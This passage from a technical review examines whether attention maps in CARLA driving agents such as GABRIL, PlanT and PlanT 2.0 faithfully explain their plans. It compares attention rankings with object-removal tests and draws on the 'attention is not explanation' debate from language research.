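As a control, researchers could train CIL++ to predict the same masks from a side output, without guiding its attention. If this model improved as much as the one with guided attention, the gain would come from the labels rather than from guiding the attention.

Testing whether the map is faithful would require removing objects from the scene, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did with another CARLA agent. The same test could be run on ordinary CIL++ and the trained version, using identical scenes. If the trained agent's map is faithful, deleting an object that is bright on the map should change the steering or acceleration more than deleting a dim one, and changes to unmarked scenery should affect the trained agent less than the ordinary one. If both agents react in the same way to the same deletions, the training changed the map but not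 what causes the agent's actions.

The most informative scenes would be those where the mask doesn't match what should affect the agent's plan. For example, the mask includes a parked car across the road, which should rarely affect the plan. It leaves out a stopped car 25 m ahead, which is beyond the 20 m limit, but a fast-moving agent should respond to that car.

### Using a driver's gaze as the target

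A human driver's gaze is more selective than a mask of object classes, which marks every nearby car whether or not it matters. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used gaze to reduce causal confusion. People drove in CARLA with an eye tracker under the monitor. The researchers chose ten Bench2Drive tasks that seemed especially likely to cause this confusion and collected 20 demonstrations of each, 71 minutes in total. Because the expert is a person, the gaze gives some evidence of why the expert acted, which a list of object classes doesn't.

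For each frame, the method draws a soft spot around the point where the driver looked. It adds wider, fainter spots for the frames just before and after, since people remember what they have seen and often look at something shortly before it becomes important. The result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the gaze mask $g_i$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \frac{\lambda}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\|\phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\big\|^2$$

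where $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ is the behaviour-cloning loss, $N$ is the number of frames and $M$ is now the number of pixels in a mask. The function $\psi$ is the convolutional network that processes image $o_i$. The function $\phi$ turns its last layer into a map by taking the size of every activation, averaging over the features at each position and applying a softmax. The agent needs no gaze data when it drives.

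These maps show where the features are strong and contain no attention weights. A feature's strength may not match how much the layers that compute the controls respond to it.

The paper proves that the agent will ignore misleading cues if the driver's gaze doesn't depend on those cues and the network's features can be reconstructed from the gaze map alone. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition fails in practice, because an agent whose features contained only the gaze would lack information it needs to drive. The real agent's features therefore contain information that isn't in the map, and the proof doesn't rule out that some of it is misleading.

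In CARLA, the method improved on behaviour cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. However, the researchers trained only one model per method, and retraining alone can produce differences of this size. Their evidence from 15 Atari games is stronger because they trained eight models for each game and method. The average gain over behaviour cloning was 13.0% in the normal games and 27.1% when the screen also displayed the player's previous action, which agents can use as a shortcut. This larger gain would be expected if the method makes agents rely less on the shortcut.

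The project page for *GABRIL* shows a left turn at a junction. The ordinary agent's map highlights the traffic lights for the side roads, while the gaze-trained agent's map highlights the oncoming cars and the light ahead. The page describes the first map as a clear sign of causal confusion. The agent could be relying on the side lights, since they change in step with its own light and so predict what the expert will do. But it may instead have strong features there that hardly affect its controls. Switching only the side lights in CARLA and recomputing each agent's controls would show whether the agent relies on them.

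A follow-up, *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), replaced the eye tracker with a vision-language model, which selects the objects that seem important for the expert's action. The training loss penalises strong features everywhere else. The paper tested agents in CARLA itself. In half of the tests, icons along the top edge of the image provided a planted shortcut by displaying the previous steering, throttle and braking. The table gives the driving scores.

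| Test | Behaviour cloning | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Training routes, no icons | 47.83 | 62.36 |
| Training routes, icons | 32.77 | 44.73 |
| New routes, no icons | 12.20 | 30.17 |
| New routes, icons | 8.83 | 26.76 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise that their agent scored highest in all four tests, but the drop in score when icons were added is more informative about the maps. On the training routes, adding the icons lowered behaviour cloning's score by 15 points and AutoFocus-IL's by nearly 18. On new routes, each agent's score fell by about 3 points, though that is a much smaller share of AutoFocus-IL's score. These differences are imprecise, with only 20 drives per test, but they give no clear sign that penalising features outside the chosen objects stopped the agent from using the icons. It drove better in general and may still have used them. Changing the icons on a fixed frame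 and checking whether the controls change would test this directly.

### Training for varied features

In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) add a loss to TCP, a one-camera agent that predicts both waypoints and direct controls and blends the two. The loss only rewards the network for having different features active in different places, and they don't choose any objects for it to attend to.

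Let $m^l_{ij}$ be the activation of feature $l$ at position $(i,j)$ and $\bar f_l$ the feature's average activation. The diversity loss is

$$\hat s^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{e^{m^l_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{m^l_{i'j'}}}\cdot\frac{\bar f_l}{\max_c \bar f_c}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{div} = -\sum_{i,j}\max_l\, \hat s^{\,l}_{ij}$$

The first fraction turns each feature's activations into shares that add up to 1, and the second reduces the influence of weak features. The loss is the negative sum of the largest share at each position. For two equally strong features, it is −1 if both are concentrated on the same position and −2 if they are concentrated on different positions. Training therefore favours features that each focus on a small area and together cover much of the image.

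On a benchmark of 16 route types, the driving score rose from 53.10 ± 2.98 to 61.87 ± 1.35 and route completion from 88% to 98%. Red-light violations fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, but stop-sign violations rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the rise in stop-sign violations to speed, since the slower original agent more often met the simulator's condition for stopping. On the public CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, the new agent scored 70.74 and their retrained copy of TCP scored 58.56.

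The result depends heavily on the weight of the diversity loss. Four of the six weights tested gave driving scores between 42.87 and 52.65, below the original agent's score. Changing the best weight tenfold in either direction removed the gain, so varied features evidently don't improve driving by themselves.

The evidence on interpretability is weaker. The maps come from EigenCam, which shows the dominant pattern in a layer's features. It doesn't use the steering or the brake in its calculation, so it can't distinguish a feature that controls the car from one that the later layers don't use. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared the bright areas with boxes around pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In Town01, the bright area covered 9% of the average box with the original agent and 30% with the new one.

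However, the share of the bright area that lay on these objects stayed at about 2%. Since coverage of the boxes tripled, the bright area must have grown roughly threefold too. Its overlap with the road also rose, from an IoU of 0.01 to 0.30. The new maps cover more of the objects largely because they cover more of the image, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of localised maps.

The paper also correlates the map's total brightness with the steering signal. The correlations were +0.12 and +0.19 for the new agent's two outputs and −0.22 and −0.06 for the original's. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn treat the positive sign as an improvement, but the sign of a steering signal only distinguishes left from right. The strongest correlation, the original agent's −0.22, means that brightness accounts for about 5% of the variation in steering.

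### Using the agent's own sensitivity as the target

An attention map can also be trained on the agent's own gradients instead of a person's idea of what matters. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *End-to-End Visual Autonomous Parking via Control-Aided Attention*, for an agent that learns to park in CARLA by imitation. During training, they compute the gradient of the agent's controls with respect to its features, and train the attention map $A$ to predict this gradient for each cell of a bird's-eye-view grid. The agent then multiplies the features in each cell by that cell's weight in $A$, so a cell with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the later layers.

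The agent parked successfully in 87.5 ± 3.7% of attempts with this attention, compared with 81.0 ± 5.4% without it and 82.4 ± 4.3% with an ordinary learned attention module. The gain is modest relative to the spread, and the car park contained no moving vehicles or pedestrians.

For explaining the agent, such a map has a better target than a mask or a driver's gaze, because an accurate map would highlight even an irrelevant wall if the agent were sensitive to it. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. An agent that is already braking fully for a pedestrian may show almost no sensitivity to small changes in the pedestrian's features, even though it would drive on if the pedestrian were deleted.

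## Testing whether the most attended vehicle is enough to drive by

An attention weight on an image patch or a grid cell rarely belongs to one object. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *PlanT*, a planner whose input is a list of vehicles and pieces of road, so each weight belongs to one item. To test the weights, they let a rule-based expert drive with only the most attended vehicle in its input. The expert drove almost as well as it did with every vehicle. The vehicles PlanT attends to most therefore matter to the expert, but the test doesn't show whether they changed PlanT's own plan.

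### A planner that reads a list

PlanT learns by imitating the expert that Chitta and colleagues used for TransFuser. Its input is a list of the vehicles within 30 m and the next two route segments, each at most 10 m long. Every item is a box seen from above with six attributes: two coordinates relative to the car, a heading, a width, a length, and either the vehicle's speed or the route segment's place in the order.

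PlanT computes its plan from the list as follows.

1. A linear layer turns the six attributes of each item into a vector of 512 numbers and adds a learned code for "vehicle" or "route segment".
2. PlanT adds a summary token to the list. This is an extra vector that starts out the same in every scene and doesn't represent any object.
3. A transformer with eight layers of eight heads mixes all the vectors. The summary token gathers information from the vehicles and the route by attention.
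4. A small recurrent network, the waypoint decoder, receives the summary token's final vector and computes four waypoints in turn, each as an offset from the one before. PID controllers convert the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake.

According to *Supplementary Material for PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022), the decoder also receives the traffic light's state and the target point. Neither passes through the transformer, so PlanT's attention can't show that the agent stopped for a red light. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) notes that the original planner's input contains no pedestrians, so the attention can't show them either.

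In the main version, the list comes from the simulator's true state, so PlanT is a planner and not a full end-to-end agent, and its attention is over a perfect description of the traffic. Renz and colleagues also built a version with a perception module, adapted from TransFuser, that estimates the list from a camera and lidar. For comparison, they built PlanCNN, a convolutional planner that receives the same true information as PlanT, drawn as a top-down image. The table gives results on Longest6, a benchmark of 36 CARLA routes that average 1.5 km.

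| Driver | Input | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT | True state | 81.36 ± 6.54 | 0.31 |
| PlanCNN | True state, as an image | 77.47 ± 1.34 | 0.43 |
| Expert | True state and other cars' controls | 76.91 ± 2.23 | 0.28 |
| PlanT with perception | Camera and lidar | 57.66 ± 5.01 | 0.97 |
| TransFuser | Camera and lidar | 47.30 ± 5.72 | 2.44 |

PlanT and PlanCNN drive about equally well. They scored 77.90 and 74.94, averaged over three training runs each, and the spread between runs was about 3 points. Adding the perception module tripled PlanT's collision rate. Renz and colleagues attribute this to detection errors and to a narrower view that leaves out everything behind the car. With the module added, PlanT can't assign attention to a car that the module missed.

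### Turning 64 attention weights into one score

For each vehicle $j$, Renz and colleagues add up the weights with which the summary token gathers information from it:

$$r_j = \sum_{l=1}^{8}\sum_{h=1}^{8} \alpha_j^{(l,h)}$$

Here $\alpha_j^{(l,h)}$ is the weight on vehicle $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. The weights in each head add up to 1 over all items, including the route segments and the summary token, so the items' scores add up to 64.

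The sum favours vehicles that get a moderate weight in every head. A van with a weight of 0.6 in one head and 0.01 in the other 63 scores 1.23, while a parked car with 0.03 in every head scores 1.92. This ranking is wrong if the waypoints depend mostly on the head that gives the van 0.6.

A list of objects also doesn't prevent the mixing that complicates NEAT's maps, so a vehicle can affect the summary token through another vehicle or a route segment. PlanT also has an auxiliary task of predicting where each vehicle will be at the next time step, and the vehicles' vectors can draw on the summary token in later layers. Some of the summary token's attention may therefore serve these predictions rather than the waypoints.

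### Letting the expert drive with one vehicle

The test repeats the following steps throughout a drive.

1. PlanT receives the full list and gives each vehicle a score. The test discards PlanT's waypoints.
2. The test hides every vehicle from the expert except the one with the highest score.
3. The expert chooses the steering and speed, and these move the car.

The result is the relative filtered driving score (RFDS), the expert's driving score under this restriction as a percentage of its normal score:

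$$\mathrm{RFDS} = 100 \times \frac{\text{driving score with only the top-ranked vehicle}}{\text{driving score with all vehicles}}$$

One vehicle can be enough because the expert sets its target speed to zero if it predicts even one collision, and further predicted collisions don't change that speed. Chitta and colleagues programmed it to forecast the traffic in steps of 50 milliseconds, up to 4 seconds ahead in intersections and 1 second elsewhere. The forecast assumes that other drivers keep their current controls and that the expert's own car doesn't brake. The collision check uses only the front half of the expert's car, so that it doesn't brake for cars approaching from behind.

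In a given scene, hiding vehicles can make the expert miss a stop but can't make it stop unnecessarily. Every ranking therefore passes if no vehicle is on a collision course. If two are, a ranking passes if it puts either of them first.

| Ranking of vehicles | RFDS |
|---|---|
| By closeness to the car | 29.13 ± 0.54 |
| PlanCNN, by effect of removal | 82.83 ± 6.79 |
| PlanT, by attention | 96.82 ± 2.12 |

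These percentages reflect route scores, not the share of scenes in which the ranking was right. On this benchmark, each collision with a vehicle multiplies a route's score by 0.6. If all routes normally scored the same, one extra collision on each of three of the 36 routes would account for PlanT's loss. Ranking by closeness lowers the score as much as two or three extra collisions on every route would.

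Choosing the nearest vehicle is a weak baseline, since that vehicle may be behind the car or waiting in the next lane. A stronger baseline would rank vehicles by how soon they would collide with the car if every vehicle kept its speed. Renz and colleagues report no such baseline, so it isn't clear how much of PlanT's score a simple rule could match.

In some of the published examples, choosing the closest vehicle would be wrong. When the car merges into a lane, PlanT gives its highest score to a vehicle approaching from behind. In another scene, two nearby cars are driving away fast, and PlanT gives the highest score to a slower car beyond them. In a failure case, it gives the highest score to a car close behind instead of the relevant vehicle.

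A score near 100 could also conceal some errors. The expert sometimes enters an intersection, predicts a collision and stops, blocking traffic or getting hit. Hiding the vehicle that triggered such a stop could improve the expert's driving and offset a collision elsewhere.

### Why PlanCNN's lower score may not mean a worse explanation

Renz and colleagues conclude from these scores that PlanT is more explainable than planners based on convolutional networks. But they ranked vehicles by attention weight only for PlanT. PlanCNN has no attention weights, so they removed each vehicle from its input image in turn and measured how far the predicted waypoints moved. The 14-point gap could come from the planner, the ranking method or both. Ranking PlanT's vehicles by removal as well would have separated these explanations.

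Removing a vehicle directly measures its effect on PlanCNN's output. If PlanCNN's waypoints depend on the wrong vehicle, a faithful ranking should put that vehicle first, and the expert will then drive badly. PlanCNN's score of 82.83 may therefore come from a more faithful explanation of a planner that relies on less suitable vehicles.

Removing vehicles one at a time can miss relevant ones, however. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car that waits to turn left while two others approach. Removing either approaching car changes nothing, because the other still blocks the turn. In such a scene, this method could rank an irrelevant vehicle highest for PlanCNN, even if PlanCNN's plan depends on the two approaching cars.

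### How a planner could pass the test and still crash

Suppose the car is driving at 4 m/s towards a junction and a van is about to cross its path. PlanT gives the van an attention score of 9 and a parked car a score of 2, but PlanT's waypoints continue straight ahead at the same speed. If we delete the van from the input list of vehicles, the waypoints stay the same.

The van has a high attention score but no effect on the plan. This can happen if the van's value vectors are short, or if the decoder does not respond to the part of the summary vector that they change. In the test, however, the expert receives the van as input, predicts a collision and stops. The scene therefore counts in PlanT's favour, even though PlanT would have hit the van if its own waypoints had controlled the car.

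A planner that ranked vehicles with a copy of the expert's collision check, but always planned to drive straight ahead at 4 m/s, would have an RFDS close to 100 and crash constantly. Renz and colleagues see it as an advantage that the score doesn't depend on driving ability, because it allows a fair comparison between better and worse drivers. But for the same reason, the score can't be used to test whether the ranking explains the planner's driving.

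PlanT is clearly not like that extreme case, because it has few collisions and so must usually respond to dangerous vehicles. Its driving score also dropped from 81.36 to 72.86 when Renz and colleagues left out the vehicles behind the car, which suggests that it normally uses them. Its attention closely matches the expert's reasons for braking, which is an achievement because PlanT learned from the expert's trajectories without labels showing which vehicle had caused a stop. Still, none of this shows that the top-ranked vehicle affected the plan in a particular scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the successor model, PlanT 2.0, can ignore oncoming traffic once it has begun to pull out around an obstacle.

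Lusvarghi and Gozalvez criticise the test because it evaluates attention through the expert's ability to avoid collisions and never measures the effect on PlanT's output. When they removed objects from PlanT 2.0's input, they found that removing some low-attention objects changed the plan, while removing some high-attention ones hardly did.

Letting PlanT drive with only its top-ranked vehicles would be a small change that brings the test closer to PlanT itself. The code released by autonomousvision (2022), the research group's software account, supports this for any number of vehicles. If PlanT planned the same waypoints with one vehicle as with the full list, that vehicle would be sufficient for the plan. In the van example, this result would prove little, because PlanT plans the same waypoints with or without the van. A researcher would also have to delete the top-ranked vehicle and check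 that the waypoints move.

*RiskBench* (Kung, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a related test for algorithms that identify risks on the road. It hides everything from a planner except the objects the algorithm flagged, then measures how close the car comes to the true hazard. If $D_{orig}$ is the smallest distance with everything visible and $D_{post}$ is the smallest with the filter, the "influenced ratio" is $|D_{orig}-D_{post}|/D_{orig}$. A car that normally passes a cyclist at 5 m but passes at 1 m with the filter gets a ratio of 0.8, which suggests that the algorithm flagged the wrong object. This suits a risk detector, which should find hazards for another system to avoid, but it doesn't test an explanation of the planner.

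### Comparing attention with what people mark as important

In *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) compared PlanT's attention with human judgement. They recorded the expert on six Longest6 routes and cut the recordings into 409 clips of 13 seconds, seen from above. They hired 188 people with US driving licences, and at least five watched each clip. Each person drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over the car at the end of the clip. For the comparison, the researchers counted an object as important if at least three people marked it and as unimportant if at most one did, and left out objects that exactly two people marked.

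The table gives average precision, which is 1 if a ranking places every important object above every unimportant one.

| Ranking | All objects | Vehicles only |
|---|---|---|
| All objects equal | 0.159 | 0.151 |
| PlanT, by attention | 0.572 | 0.577 |
| By closeness to the car | 0.630 | 0.614 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.710 | 0.688 |

The vehicle figures are safer to use because the original PlanT has no pedestrians in its input. Ranking by attention is far better than no ranking but slightly worse than ranking by closeness. On another measure, the best F1 score over all thresholds, the two are practically tied for vehicles (0.598 for attention and 0.593 for closeness). Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study as evidence that attention can be an accurate guide to safety-relevant objects, which is a more favourable reading than these results support.

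Ranking vehicles by closeness worked badly in the expert's test and well here because importance is defined differently in the two tests. The expert needs only one vehicle on a collision course. Gupta and colleagues count every object that might affect the driving, such as a car alongside that could change lanes. They suggest that PlanT misses many of these because it plans only four waypoints ahead and predicts other vehicles only one step ahead, so its attention goes mostly to the few nearest objects.

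Matching human labels is also a poor test of faithfulness. Gupta and colleagues' method combines several scores, one of which measures how much deleting a vehicle from the lidar data shifts a driving agent's waypoints. Although this score measures an actual effect on the plan, on its own it agreed with human labels less than PlanT's attention did, with an average precision of 0.466. The comparison isn't exact because the score comes from a different agent, LAV.

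Lusvarghi and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. They placed a single car at an otherwise empty T-junction in one of CARLA's towns and measured its effect on the path planned by Autoware, an open-source driving system. When the other car was going to turn left at the junction, the planned positions shifted by 6.1 m on average. When it stopped and gave way, they didn't shift. Human annotators had labelled a car in the second situation as important. That is sensible advice for a driver, but a faithful explanation of Autoware's plan would have left the car out.

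## Removing objects and comparing the effect with attention

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed each object in turn from more than 80,000 CARLA scenes and compared the effect on PlanT 2.0's plan with the planner's attention weights. The weights usually identified the relevant object when only one affected the plan. When two did, the weights identified about half of them, and many of the objects they highlighted had no measurable effect on the plan.

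### The dispute over attention in language research

Researchers first made this comparison with text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the output. They mostly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and mix information about other words into each word's vector before the attention layer weights it.

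One of their measures of importance was leave-one-out, which deletes a single word and records how much the output changes. They ranked words by this change and by attention, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For film reviews, τ was about 0.3, meaning the rankings put roughly 65% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For messages about hockey and baseball, τ was between 0.05 and 0.14.

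The agreement was much better in simple networks that process each word separately. With importance measured by gradients, τ for film reviews was about 0.65 in these networks and 0.37 in the recurrent ones. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent networks do worse because they mix information between words. Each attention weight then applies to a vector that contains information about many words, but the map shows the weight over only one. Transformers in driving agents also mix information between their inputs.

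Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights to test whether the output would change. In one negative film review, the attention fell mostly on the word "waste", but a very different set of weights that favoured "was" gave the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the weights also had little effect on the predictions for many texts. The main exception was a network that detected diabetes in hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis.

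Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its attention weights together with its other layers, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, may be ones that no trained network would produce. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

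They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. This worked, though the weights differed less than the hand-made ones did. On film reviews, such a network matched the original's accuracy with very different attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the weights to guide a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. But the test measures how useful the weights are to another network, much as the filtered-expert test measures how useful PlanT's attention is to the expert. It doesn't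 show that the original network relied on the highlighted words.

Both sides thus allow that attention can be informative without reliably showing what caused an output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers. Higher weights tended to have more effect on the output, but gradient-based rankings often predicted these effects better than the weights did. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), later work argued that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task.

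*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models that had been told not to use a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction received almost the same share of attention when the model obeyed (1.2%) as when it used the word anyway (1.1%).

### Blacking out what a steering network attends to

Kim and Canny applied this kind of test to driving in 2017, before the dispute over language models began. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, they trained a network on about 16 hours of real driving to predict steering from front-camera images. The network divides each image into 200 cells and gives each cell an attention weight. Unlike Cultrera and colleagues' 2020 agent, it keeps the cells' weighted vectors in order instead of adding them up.

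They then filtered the attention map as follows.

1. Scatter 500 points over the image, with more points where the attention is higher.
2. Group nearby points into blobs, using several consecutive frames.
3. Black out the pixels inside one blob and predict the steering again.
4. Keep the blob on the map only if the prediction gets worse.

The filter removed 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another. Kim and Canny explain that attention has to pass on everything that might matter, so that later layers can select what does. For example, their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand. A bright area in such a map shows what might affect the network's output, but most of the bright areas in this network's maps had no effect.

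Adding attention didn't make the steering less accurate. On recordings of highway and city driving from the company Comma.ai, the average error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention and 2.54 or 2.58 degrees without.

The percentages need some caution because the number of blobs counted as irrelevant depends on how small a change counts as no effect. The filter also keeps a blob only if hiding it makes the prediction worse, so it could discard one that had caused a steering error. Because it tests only areas with high attention, it can show that some of them don't affect the prediction, but it can't find a cause that the attention map missed.

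### Removing objects to find what stopped a driver

In *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, Li, Chan and Chen (2020) removed whole objects rather than patches of pixels. They trained a network on recordings of human drivers to predict "go" or "stop" from about one second of video. The "stop" label also covered yielding and swerving. When the network predicted "stop", they removed each vehicle or pedestrian in turn and recalculated the prediction. They took the cause to be the object whose removal gave the highest score for "go".

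To remove an object, they masked its pixels and deleted its vector from the network. The convolutional layers were a type designed to fill in missing parts of images, so these layers could treat the masked area as missing rather than as a black object.

They compared the chosen object with the one that annotators had marked as the driver's reason for stopping or swerving. The chosen object counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotated box enough to meet a threshold. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten increasingly strict thresholds.

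| Method | Crossing vehicle | Crossing pedestrian | Parked vehicle | Congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random object | 15.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Highest object attention | 36.5 | 21.2 | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Pixel attention, then masking | 41.9 | 21.5 | 34.6 | 62.7 |
| Object removal | 43.0 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 81.0 |

Removing objects did best in all four situations, and attention alone did worst apart from random choice. The difference between removal and attention was largest in congestion, where attention was barely better than chance. The third method adapts Kim and Canny's filter by masking only objects that receive enough attention. It did almost as well as full removal for crossing vehicles, so most of the benefit there came from testing the effects of objects, even if only some were tested.

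As with Gupta and colleagues' labels, agreement with the annotators doesn't measure how faithful an explanation is to the network. Li and colleagues also retrained the network for the attention method, so the comparison is between explanations of two different networks.

Their training procedure shows how much the results of the removal test depend on the network. In scenes labelled "go", they sometimes removed a random object during training and kept the label, assuming that a driver who wasn't stopping would still not stop. With this training, accuracy for parked vehicles rose from 24.7% to 39.8%. The removal test was the same, but the network had learned to handle scenes with missing objects.

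### PlanT 2.0 as a test case

Removing an object is much easier in PlanT 2.0, because its input is a list of objects. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed it partly for such experiments. Each object is a box with a position, size, heading and speed, and the list can contain vehicles, emergency vehicles, pedestrians, obstacles at roadworks, stop signs and traffic lights. A separate linear layer for each class turns the box into a vector.

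Three further vectors describe the rest of the scene. The first comes from a small convolutional network that processes a top-down picture of the road, 64 m on each side. The second encodes the speed limit, and the third encodes 20 points along the route, spaced a metre apart. The car's own speed isn't an input because adding it made the planner drive worse in early tests.

A transformer with eight layers and eight heads per layer processes these vectors together with 28 learned output tokens. Eight of the tokens produce waypoints a quarter of a second apart, and the other 20 produce a path with points a metre apart. Each token yields an offset from the previous point. The controller steers along the path and calculates the target speed from the distance between the third and fourth waypoints.

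PlanT 2.0 learned from about 500,000 samples recorded by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. It scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive, compared with 97.0 for the expert, and slightly outscored the expert on Longest6 v2. The removal results therefore come from a planner that drives well on CARLA benchmarks.

### Measuring the effect of one object

For each scene, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran PlanT 2.0 once with the full list and once without each object $o$. They measured the change in target speed, $\Delta v_o$, in metres per second, and the average distance between corresponding points of the two planned paths, $d_o$, in metres. The relevance of the object is

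$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0},\ \frac{d_o}{1.5}\right)$$

An object counts as relevant if $R_o$ is greater than 1. Because $R_o$ is the larger of the two ratios, an object can be relevant for braking, steering or both. A slow car ahead on a single-lane road would mainly affect the speed. On a road with a second lane, the same car might affect only the path, because PlanT 2.0 plans to overtake it.

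The divisors are noise floors, which account for the effect of object order on the plan. PlanT 2.0 adds a code to each object for its place in the list, so reordering the same objects can change its plan. Removing an object can also change the others' places. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the plan varied with order alone and set each floor at the 99th percentile of that variation.

The floors also show that the planner is sensitive to the order of the list. In about one case in a hundred, changing only the order altered the target speed by more than 2 m/s (7.2 km/h). The order has no meaning on the road, and an attention map cannot show its influence.

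### Turning attention into a list of relevant objects

An output token has 64 attention weights for each object, one per head and layer. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested three ways of combining them.

- **Last layer** averages the eight heads of the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- **Sum** adds up all 64 weights, as Renz and colleagues did for the original PlanT.
- **Rollout** is Abnar and Zuidema's method of multiplying the weights through the layers, after averaging the heads in each. Before multiplying, it adds the identity matrix to each layer's table of weights, to account for information that bypasses the attention in that layer.

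With every method, they added an object's scores over the third and fourth waypoint tokens and all 20 path tokens. This may understate the importance of a vehicle that affects only the speed, because it may receive high attention from just two of the 22 tokens, while one that affects the path may receive it from 20. Scoring speed and path separately would show how much this matters.

The final step determines which objects the attention picks out. The method ranks the objects from highest to lowest score and divides each score by the next one down. It finds the first ratio above a threshold β, then flags the higher-scoring object in that pair and every object ranked above it. If no ratio exceeds β, it flags nothing.

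Raising β can therefore move the line further down or empty a scene's list of objects, but it never shortens the list to fewer objects that still include some. A high β makes the method more selective because the method then lists no objects in scenes where no clear gap separates the scores.

### An invented scene

Suppose PlanT 2.0 is approaching a junction and plans to drive at 3.0 m/s. A van is crossing, another car is leaving the junction ahead, a parked car narrows the lane, and a cyclist is following the agent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

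| Removed object | New target speed | Change in path | Relevance $R$ | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 3.6 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| Crossing van | 7.0 m/s | 0.3 m | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| Cyclist behind | 3.0 m/s | 0.15 m | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Parked car | 3.4 m/s | 1.8 m | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Removing the van raises the planned speed by 4.0 m/s, which gives a relevance of 4.0 / 2.0 = 2.0. Removing the parked car hardly changes the speed but shifts the path by 1.8 m, which gives a relevance of 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2. The van and the parked car are relevant, and the other two objects are not.

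The attention scores fall by ratios of 1.05, 1.06 and 1.8. With β = 1.1, the line comes after the cyclist, so the method flags the car ahead, the van and the cyclist. Precision, the share of flagged objects that are relevant, is one in three. Recall, the share of relevant objects that the method flags, is one in two. With β = 2.0, the method flags nothing and recall is zero.

### What the comparison found

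The last layer had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. One likely reason is that an output token can collect information about a vehicle in an early layer and keep it, so it needs little attention to that vehicle in the last layer. Pictures drawn from the final layer alone, such as the published examples for TransFuser, may therefore be misleading.

Of the other two methods, Sum found more of the relevant objects, including those that only a few heads attended to strongly. Rollout gave fewer false alarms because it favours objects with high attention through many layers.

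The next table breaks down the results for Sum, in per cent. It gives recall at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0, the thresholds at which each was highest, so no single threshold produced both sets of results.

| Measure | Straight road, single-lane | Straight road, multi-lane | Intersection, single-lane | Intersection, multi-lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
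| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Precision, one flagged object | 27.9 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Precision, two flagged objects | 25.8 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 47.3 |

On single-lane straight roads, attention found the relevant object almost every time. It did worse on multi-lane roads and worse still at intersections. When there were two relevant objects, recall was just under 50% everywhere, as expected if attention usually found one of the two.

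Precision, by contrast, was higher at intersections, where about half of the flagged objects were irrelevant, compared with nearly three-quarters on straight roads. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that intersections contain more conflicts, so an object flagged there is more likely to matter.

The high recall and low precision on single-lane roads may have the same cause. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that attention tends to pick the object directly ahead, possibly because PDM-Lite sets its speed by the vehicle in front. If attention picked the vehicle ahead in every scene, and that vehicle affected the plan in 28% of them, recall would be close to 100% and precision would be 28%. Such a map would look right whenever the car slowed for traffic, but it would look the same when the vehicle ahead was driving away. Using a rule that always flags the object ahead as a baseline would show how much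 attention adds.

In two published scenes, attention misses a relevant vehicle. In the first, slower vehicles block both lanes ahead, and removing either changes the plan, but attention highlights only the one in the car's own lane. In the second, attention highlights a vehicle that is leaving the intersection and misses one that is crossing the car's path. The second error makes the explanation more misleading, because a reader would attribute the plan to the wrong vehicle.

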